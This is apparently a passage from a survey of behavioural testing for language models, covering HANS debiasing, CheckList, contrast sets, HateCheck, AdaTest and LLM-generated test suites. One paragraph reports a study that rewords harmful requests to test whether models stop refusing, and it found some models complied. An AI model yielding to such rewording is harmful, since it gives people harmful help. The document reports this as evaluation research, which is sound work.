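| BERT, product of experts | 63.8 ± 4.1% | 54.3 ± 18.9% | 15.3 ± 2.7% | 29.0 ± 1.9% |
| BERT, with extra weights | 65.0 ± 4.4% | 55.5 ± 18.5% | 19.3 ± 5.3% | 34.7 ± 0.9% |
| RoBERTa, ordinary | 74.5 ± 1.4% | 80.5 ± 5.5% | 30.2 ± 6.7% | 40.7 ± 4.4% |
| RoBERTa, with extra weights | 78.6 ± 0.6% | 90.2 ± 3.4% | 39.8 ± 6.8% | 55.2 ± 3.8% |

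BERT's MNLI accuracy fell by no more than 1.2 points with either version of product of experts. Its gain on the overlap items was large but unstable, with the three runs of plain product of experts scoring 50.9, 74.7 and 37.4 percent. A simpler method, which searches for single words that predict a label, resulted in a score of 40 percent, but it was run only once, so the advantage of UNMASK's patterns is uncertain.

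Part of the gain also came with lower accuracy on entailed items. Ravuru and Srivastava write that accuracy on these items stayed above 97 percent, but the scores in the table imply about 93 percent for BERT with extra weights.

The rewording test ranked the methods differently. Product of experts reduced the average effect of removing a pattern by 52 percent, with a wide spread between runs. Retraining only BERT's final classifier on balanced groups reduced it by 62 percent, but did not improve the HANS score and lowered the MNLI score by 3.4 points. (Korakakis and colleagues had found that the same general approach raised the HANS score by ten points.) Relying less on the discovered patterns therefore did not guarantee better answers on HANS. A less accurate classifier may also be less confident, which would make the effect of rewording look smaller.

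### Experiments that could decide between the explanations

Ravuru and Srivastava also erased the directions of the verified patterns from the models' states. RoBERTa's accuracy on non-entailed overlap items rose from 80.5 to 94.9 percent, but its accuracy on entailed HANS items fell to 59 percent. BERT lost about 15 points on MNLI. Erasing overlap would be expected to cause such losses if the models need it to recognize entailments, but the erased patterns also included negation and sentence length, so the losses may have had another cause.

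A more decisive experiment would erase only information about overlap from a model that debiasing has already improved. If the model uses this information to discount overlap, erasing it should reduce accuracy on non-entailed HANS items more than erasing the same number of random directions does. If the model no longer uses the information, accuracy should hardly change.

To test whether a new classifier can reuse the shortcut, researchers could freeze a debiased BERT model and retrain its classifier on ordinary MNLI, as Orgad and colleagues did for occupation classification. If the shortcut is still available, accuracy on the non-entailed HANS items should drop back toward that of an ordinary model. If compression measures how available the shortcut is, the drop should be largest in the models with the highest compression. Both explanations could be right, because a model may need information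 about overlap to make correct inferences, and a new classifier could use the same information as a shortcut.

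## CheckList: testing capabilities one by one

CheckList is a method for writing behavioral tests of language software, and a tool that generates the test sentences. *Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) adapted the method from software engineering, where testers often check what a program does with chosen inputs without looking at its code. While HANS tests for three specific rules in one task, CheckList starts from a list of abilities a system should have, such as handling negation, and testers can apply it to almost any task.

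### Capabilities and test types

A tester fills in a grid. The rows are capabilities, and Ribeiro and colleagues suggest at least ten: vocabulary, taxonomy (synonyms and opposites), robustness to typos and irrelevant changes, named entities, fairness, temporal order, negation, coreference (what a pronoun refers to), semantic roles (who did what to whom) and logic. The columns are three types of test:

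- A minimum functionality test is a set of simple labeled examples, all aimed at one behavior.
- An invariance test changes an input in a way that should not affect the answer.
- A directional expectation test changes an input in a way that should move the answer in a known direction, or at least not in the opposite one.

The last two types compare a system's answers before and after the change, so they usually need no correct labels. This lets testers use ordinary unlabeled text, such as tweets to airlines.

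### One test of each type

Suppose the system under test labels sentences as positive, neutral or negative. A minimum functionality test for negation might use the template "I {negation} {verb} the {thing}", with these words:

- negation: didn't, can't say I
- verb: love, like
- thing: food, flight, service

The tool combines them in every possible way, which gives 2 × 2 × 3 = 12 sentences, all negative. Suppose the system copes with "didn't" but labels every sentence with "can't say I" as positive. Then

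$$\text{failure rate}=\frac{\text{failed cases}}{\text{all cases}}=\frac{6}{12}=50\%$$

A tester who had thought only of "didn't" would have recorded 0 percent. The failure rate depends on the mix of words in the template, so it doesn't estimate how often customers will see the error. The tool can help testers find more words by masking a position ("I really ___ the flight") and using RoBERTa to suggest words for it, which the tester then sorts into positive, negative and neutral.

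Here is one case of each of the other two types, with invented probabilities:

| Test type | Change | Probability of "positive" | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invariance, named entities | "The crew on my flight to Cuba were kind", with "Canada" instead of "Cuba" | 0.85 before, 0.45 after; the label changes to neutral | Fail, because the label changed and the probability moved by more than 0.1 |
| Directional expectation, vocabulary | "Your service is slow", with "You are lame" added | 0.10 before, 0.25 after | Fail, because an insult raised the score by more than 0.1 |

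A system that answered "neutral" to everything would pass both of these tests, so they work best alongside minimum functionality tests. In *Cross-functional Analysis of Generalisation in Behavioural Learning*, Luz de Araujo and Roth (2023) also found directional tests of limited use for a BERT sentiment model, whose average confidence of 0.97 left little room for its scores to move.

### Failures on three tasks

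Ribeiro and colleagues tested three commercial sentiment services, from Microsoft, Google and Amazon. They also tested BERT and RoBERTa models fine-tuned on film reviews, which had scored 92.7 and 94.8 percent on the usual test data. The table gives failure rates.

| Test | Example | Microsoft | Google | Amazon | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plainly positive or negative words | That cabin crew is extraordinary. | 4.0% | 15.0% | 2.8% | 0.0% | 0.2% |
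| Change of location (invariance) | … San Jose / Denver | 7.0% | 20.8% | 14.8% | 7.6% | 6.4% |
| Added insult (directional) | … You are lame. | 0.8% | 34.6% | 5.0% | 0.0% | 13.2% |
| Opinion that changed over time | I used to hate this airline, although now I like it. | 41.0% | 36.6% | 42.2% | 18.8% | 11.0% |
| Simple negation of a negative | The food is not poor. | 18.8% | 54.2% | 29.4% | 13.2% | 2.6% |
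| Negation at the end | I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't. | 100.0% | 90.4% | 100.0% | 84.8% | 7.2% |

The two research models, BERT and RoBERTa, did better than the commercial services on most tests, although they were trained only on film reviews and the services list social media as a use case. The exceptions were mainly tests with neutral sentences, which BERT and RoBERTa failed up to 98 percent of the time because their training data had no neutral label.

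About 18 percent of the film-review validation sentences contain a negation, and BERT labeled 91.5 percent of those correctly. Yet it failed on 85 percent of the template sentences that end in "but it wasn't". Real reviews probably contain other words that reveal the opinion, which the template removes.

The second task was to decide whether two questions from the website Quora mean the same thing. BERT and RoBERTa both scored about 91 percent on the usual test data, above human accuracy. But BERT failed 98.0 percent of pairs that differed only in "before" and "after", and RoBERTa failed 34.4 percent. Replacing a name in only one of the questions guarantees different meanings, but BERT failed 35.1 percent of these pairs and RoBERTa failed 30.1 percent.

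For the third task, reading comprehension, the researchers used a larger BERT model. It failed every item of the kind "Aaron is an editor. Mark is an actor. Who is not an actor?" It also failed 49.4 percent of items that required telling a job from a nationality. Some errors depended on gender. Given "John is not a doctor, Mary is" and asked who is a doctor, the model wrongly chose the man 89.1 percent of the time. With the names reversed, it wrongly chose the woman only 3.2 percent of the time.

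### Two studies with users

Microsoft's sentiment service had already been through many rounds of testing and repair, and its developers had their own test sets for phenomena such as negation. Ribeiro and colleagues spent about five hours with the team. The developers thought of roughly 30 tests and had time for about 20, including some that the researchers had not considered, such as hashtags ("#IHateYou") and implicit negation ("I wish it was good"). The team found many previously unknown bugs and said they would adopt the method. The evidence is encouraging but informal, since there was no comparison group and the researchers helped implement the tests.

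The second study was a controlled experiment in which eighteen practitioners had two hours to test BERT on the Quora task. Only one had worked with that dataset before. One group of six had no guidance, another had the list of capabilities, and the third had both the list and the template tool. All the participants wrote only minimum functionality tests.

| Average per person | No guidance | Capabilities | Capabilities and templates |
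|---|---|---|---|
| Tests written | 5.8 | 10.2 | 13.5 |
| Cases per test | 7.3 | 5.0 | 198.0 |
| Capabilities covered | 3.2 | 7.5 | 7.8 |
| Bugs worth fixing | 2.2 | 5.5 | 6.2 |

With the full set of aids, people wrote more than twice as many tests and found almost three times as many bugs. Most of the gain came from a short list of things to consider, since the template tool raised the number of bugs only from 5.5 to 6.2. The groups were small and the participants rated the severity of each bug themselves, although an outside rater reached nearly the same totals.

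### Finding failures before knowing the rule

McCoy and colleagues built HANS around a hypothesis about which shortcuts work on MNLI. A CheckList tester can discover that a system mishandles passives without first having a hypothesis about why, but the failure rate does not identify the rule behind the failures.

Several tests together can suggest one. RoBERTa's failures on Quora-style questions with two names form a clear pattern:

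| Pair | Order of the names | Same meaning? | RoBERTa failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does Anna love Benjamin? / Is Benjamin loved by Anna? | Reversed | Yes | 98.6% |
| Is Nicole related to Heather? / Is Heather related to Nicole? | Reversed | Yes | 100.0% |
| Does Danielle support Alyssa? / Is Danielle supported by Alyssa? | Kept | No | 100.0% |
| Is Sean hurting Ethan? / Is Ethan hurting Sean? | Reversed | No | 100.0% |

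The first three rows fit a simple shortcut, which is to treat two questions as duplicates if the names come in the same order and as different otherwise. A model using this shortcut should get the fourth row right, yet RoBERTa's failure rate there is 100 percent. The likely explanation is a mistake in the test. Luz de Araujo and Roth found that the released suite labels the pairs in this row as duplicates, and they corrected the labels. If the published failure rate used the original labels, RoBERTa was right on all of these pairs, though for the wrong reason. The next step would be to confirm the shortcut with a challenge set in the style of HANS.

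### Contrast sets: editing real test items

Template sentences are short and repetitive. In *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) proposed starting from real test items instead. People who know a dataset well, ideally its creators, make small edits to its test items that change the correct answer. The original and its edited versions form a contrast set. Most of the original wording stays, including any give-away words, so a model that relies on those words will keep its old answer and be wrong.

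For example, "They demanded talks with local US commanders" becomes "They demanded talks with great urgency", so the "with" phrase modifies "demanded" instead of "talks". The editors did not look at any model's answers while they worked, to avoid tailoring the items to one model's weaknesses. For most datasets, an edit took one to three minutes, so 1,000 items took about a week of work.

Gardner and colleagues did this for ten datasets. They also measured consistency, the share of contrast sets in which a model gets every item right, including the original.

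| Task | Original items | Edited items | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film-review sentiment (BERT) | 93.8% | 84.2% | 77.8% |
| Yes-or-no questions (RoBERTa) | 86.1% | 71.1% | 59.0% |
| Reading comprehension with arithmetic | 79.9% | 54.2% | 39.0% |
| Attaching phrases such as "with …" (parser) | 64.7% | 46.0% | 17.3% |

Consistency is always lower than accuracy because the model must get both versions right. For film reviews, independent errors on the two versions would give a consistency of 0.938 × 0.842 = 79 percent, so consistency adds little to the accuracy figures. For the parser, independent errors would give 30 percent, but the actual consistency is 17.3 percent. The parser often got one version right and the other wrong, as it would if it chose the attachment from the words before "with" and ignored what followed.

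The edited items were not simply harder. Team members who had not written them scored 93.9 percent on the edited film reviews and 94.3 percent on the originals, although on one reading dataset their scores fell from 95.2 percent on the originals to 88.4 percent on the edited items.

Contrast sets and CheckList complement each other. Items in contrast sets stay close to the text a model was built for, but an expert has to edit each one, while a CheckList template can produce hundreds of cases in minutes. CheckList shares a limitation that Gardner and colleagues point out in contrast sets, which have only "negative predictive power". Failures show that something is wrong, but passing does not show that a model has learned the task.

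### HateCheck and the choice of what to test

One objection to CheckList is that testers find only the problems they think to look for. The list of capabilities helps, but testers still have to imagine the cases. *Beyond Testers' Biases* (2023) describes testers as exploring opportunistically around ideas they already have, and offers them a map of related concepts generated by a language model.

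Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2020) built *HateCheck*, a test suite for hate speech detectors, after reviewing earlier research and interviewing 21 employees of 16 organizations that deal with online hate. Several interviewees worried that detectors penalize people who quote hateful posts to object to them, so the suite includes a test for that. Of its 29 tests, 18 contain hateful content and 11 contain harmless content that resembles it.

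To check their labels, the researchers also had five trained annotators judge each of 3,901 cases. The team dropped every case on which fewer than four annotators agreed with the intended label, along with all other cases from the same templates, which left 3,728. They then tested two BERT models, each trained on a different collection of tweets, and two commercial services.

| Content (accuracy) | Correct label | BERT 1 | BERT 2 | Perspective (Google Jigsaw) | SiftNinja |
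|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I hate [group]" | Hateful | 88.6% | 90.7% | 98.6% | 7.9% |
| "No [group] deserves to die" | Not hateful | 12.8% | 12.0% | 3.8% | 96.2% |
| "We are a group of [group]" | Not hateful | 20.6% | 58.7% | 84.1% | 100.0% |
| Quoting hate in order to condemn it | Not hateful | 26.6% | 32.9% | 15.6% | 79.8% |

SiftNinja's good results on harmless content mean little, because it labeled almost everything as harmless. The other three seem to have relied on words such as "die" and the names of groups, and made little use of the rest of the sentence.

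Quoted hate remained a problem for later models. *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions* (2025) reports that Llama-3, Flan-T5 and Mistral, prompted with various definitions of hate speech, were wrong on 94, 85 and 77 percent of these items, respectively. Negated hate had become easier, with error rates of 37 percent for Llama-3 and 22 percent for Flan-T5. *Multilingual HateCheck* (2022) extended the tests to ten languages, and *SEAHateCheck* (2026) adapted the approach to Southeast Asian languages.

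*Same Sentence, Different Construct* (November 2026) used HateCheck to test four current language models, including DeepSeek Flash and GLM-5.3-Flash. It links the HateCheck cases into 2,046 pairs. The correct label differs in 600 pairs, as in contrast sets, and stays the same in the other 1,446, as in invariance tests.

### Unnatural and mislabeled tests

Some suites have lacked HateCheck's quality control. *AEON* (2022) warns that generated test cases are often unnatural or inconsistently labeled, which causes false alarms. CheckList itself has some awkward sentences, such as "I don't think, given my history with airplanes, that this is an amazing staff".

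Ribeiro and colleagues partly answer these objections. Invariance and directional tests can start from real text, and even a very simple sentence may be a fair test, since a system that can't handle "The food is not poor" has a problem. This addresses the concern about stilted sentences, but only checking can catch wrong labels.

Automatic scoring can cause false alarms too. *Specification-Based Testing of Large Language Models* (Moshood, Bolante and colleagues, 2026) turned developers' written safety claims into tests and reworded harmful requests to see whether two models would stop refusing them. Automatic classifiers flagged 312 apparent failures. People checked them and found only 19 real failures, in which the reworded request kept its harmful intent and the model complied.

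### Training on the tests

The easiest way to fix the failures a test finds is to train on similar examples. McCoy and colleagues had already found that BERT's gains from training on HANS templates transferred to some withheld constructions but not others. In *Checking HateCheck*, Luz de Araujo and Roth (2022) ran a similar experiment on hate speech, fine-tuning BERT on part of HateCheck and withholding single tests, classes of tests, or all cases about one group of people.

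After training on HateCheck, the model's accuracy improved on withheld tests and withheld groups but not on withheld classes, and its results on ordinary tweets got worse. For one harmless tweet, in which someone asks for a scholarship with spaces between the letters, the probability the model gave to "not hateful" fell from 98 percent to 1 percent. All of HateCheck's cases with spaced-out letters are hateful, so the model had probably learned a new shortcut from the test suite.

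In a 2023 study, Luz de Araujo and Roth repeated the experiment with CheckList's own suites. When they fine-tuned a reading-comprehension model on test cases alone, its exact-match score on ordinary questions fell from 84.58 to 3.82 percent. Its combined score implies that it passed roughly 90 percent of new cases from the tests it had trained on. Judged only by the test suite, the model would have seemed much improved.

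Mixing ordinary training data with the test cases prevented the collapse. The table gives the combined score for this approach, a harmonic mean of the suite's pass rate and the ordinary score:

$$G=\frac{2\,s_{\text{suite}}\,s_{\text{ordinary}}}{s_{\text{suite}}+s_{\text{ordinary}}}$$

| Task | No training on tests | Tests seen in training | Withheld tests | Withheld capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
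| Sentiment | 72.9 | 94.2 | 91.0 | 80.1 |
| Duplicate questions | 74.7 | 94.0 | 77.9 | 72.6 |
| Reading comprehension | 67.6 | 91.4 | 66.5 | 64.4 |

Training on the tests taught sentiment models something that carried over to new capabilities. On the other two tasks, it brought no gain on new capabilities, and the scores ended two to three points lower than they started. A test suite can therefore guide training, but its score then no longer measures what it did before, so a developer needs new tests.

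### AdaTest: a language model proposes the tests

Ribeiro and Lundberg (2022), in *Adaptive Testing and Debugging of NLP Models*, introduced AdaTest, which makes fresh tests cheap. It works in a loop:

1. The tester supplies a few tests on one topic.
2. A language model, GPT-3 in their experiments, writes many similar ones.
3. The tool runs them on the system under test and ranks them by how badly the system does.
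4. The tester looks at the top few, discards invalid ones and keeps the rest.
5. The kept tests go into the next prompt, so the suggestions move toward the system's weak points.

In one session, a sentiment service gave "This is not good" a probability of 0 of being positive. A few rounds later, the tester had arrived at "I didn't think the eggs were very good", which the service gave a probability of 0.94 of being positive.

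Ten people with experience in the field found about five times as many failures per minute with AdaTest as with CheckList. In a separate group, 24 people without technical training found about ten times as many with AdaTest as with a tool that only displayed the model's predictions as they typed. Some of the failures were on topics where models had failed only 0 to 4 percent of the original CheckList tests. Microsoft's service had passed simple fairness checks such as "I am a black woman", but testing with AdaTest soon showed that it labeled "I am a racial minority" as negative.

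This is strong evidence for the objection about imagination, and AdaTest only partly solves the problem. People in the study wrote harmless political statements that a toxicity detector wrongly flagged, some for their own side and some for the other. Independent raters from the side a statement was written for accepted it about twice as often when the writer also belonged to that side. A language model can suggest variations, but the tester still decides what counts as a valid test.

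AdaTest also retrains the system on the failures and then searches for new ones. After a RoBERTa model learned that neutral statements about immigration are not negative, it began to label "I oppose the Muslim ban" as neutral too. Another round corrected this. Ribeiro and Lundberg compared this procedure with training on CheckList templates for six topics of the Quora task. Accuracy on PAWS, a harder set of paraphrase pairs, rose from 44.4 to 53.8 percent with AdaTest but fell to 32.9 percent with the templates. Both methods lowered accuracy on ordinary Quora pairs by less than one point.

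### Generated suites and current models

Later tools automate more of the work. Xing, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *AutoTestForge*, estimate that a person needs about an hour to write five to seven templates. Their system has language models write the templates, fills them with the CheckList tool, and checks each label by a vote among several models. Its tests exposed errors in about 31 percent of sentiment cases and 35 percent of sentence similarity cases, more than existing suites did.

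Voting removes random mistakes but not shared ones. In 2019 the Microsoft and Amazon services both failed every sentence of the type "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't", so a majority vote among the three commercial services would have mislabeled all of them. *SYNTHEVAL* (2024) uses language models to generate the tests and people to turn the patterns they see in the failures into templates.

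*Test It Before You Trust It* (Racharak, Ragkhitwetsagul and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash on inputs with CheckList-style changes, using 50 items per task. On yes-or-no questions without background text or examples, GPT-4o passed 86 percent of the tests with typos but only 66 percent of those with negation, while Gemini passed 72 and 60 percent, respectively.

However, the negation results are hard to trust. One test changes "common" to "not uncommon" in a question about penguins in Miami. Under the stated rule, the answer should flip, although the two phrases mean nearly the same thing. Another test adds "female" to a question about seating every US Chief Justice on an airplane and counts a changed answer as possible bias, but no woman has held that office, so adding the word changes the question.

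There is better evidence that negation is still difficult. Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) found in *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* that when a question was negated, recent language models repeated the original answer 37 to 71 percent of the time, for instance answering "Madrid" to "What is not the capital of Spain?" Few people would ask such a question, but the correct behavior is clear, which is what a minimum functionality test requires.

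Many current systems write free text or carry out tasks, so testers can't simply compare a predicted label with the expected one. *Rethinking Testing for LLM Applications* (2025) notes that a single input may have several correct answers. A second language model can grade the answers, but *Acceptance-Test-Driven Evaluation Protocols for Business-Centric LLM Systems* (2026) warns that such graders favor longer answers and are sensitive to the order of the answers. It recommends combining these graders with fixed checks and human review.

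*AdaT²* (2026) uses written rules to decide what an agent should do. It generates tests for customer-service agents in four areas, including airlines and banking, with cases on either side of each limit in the company's policy.
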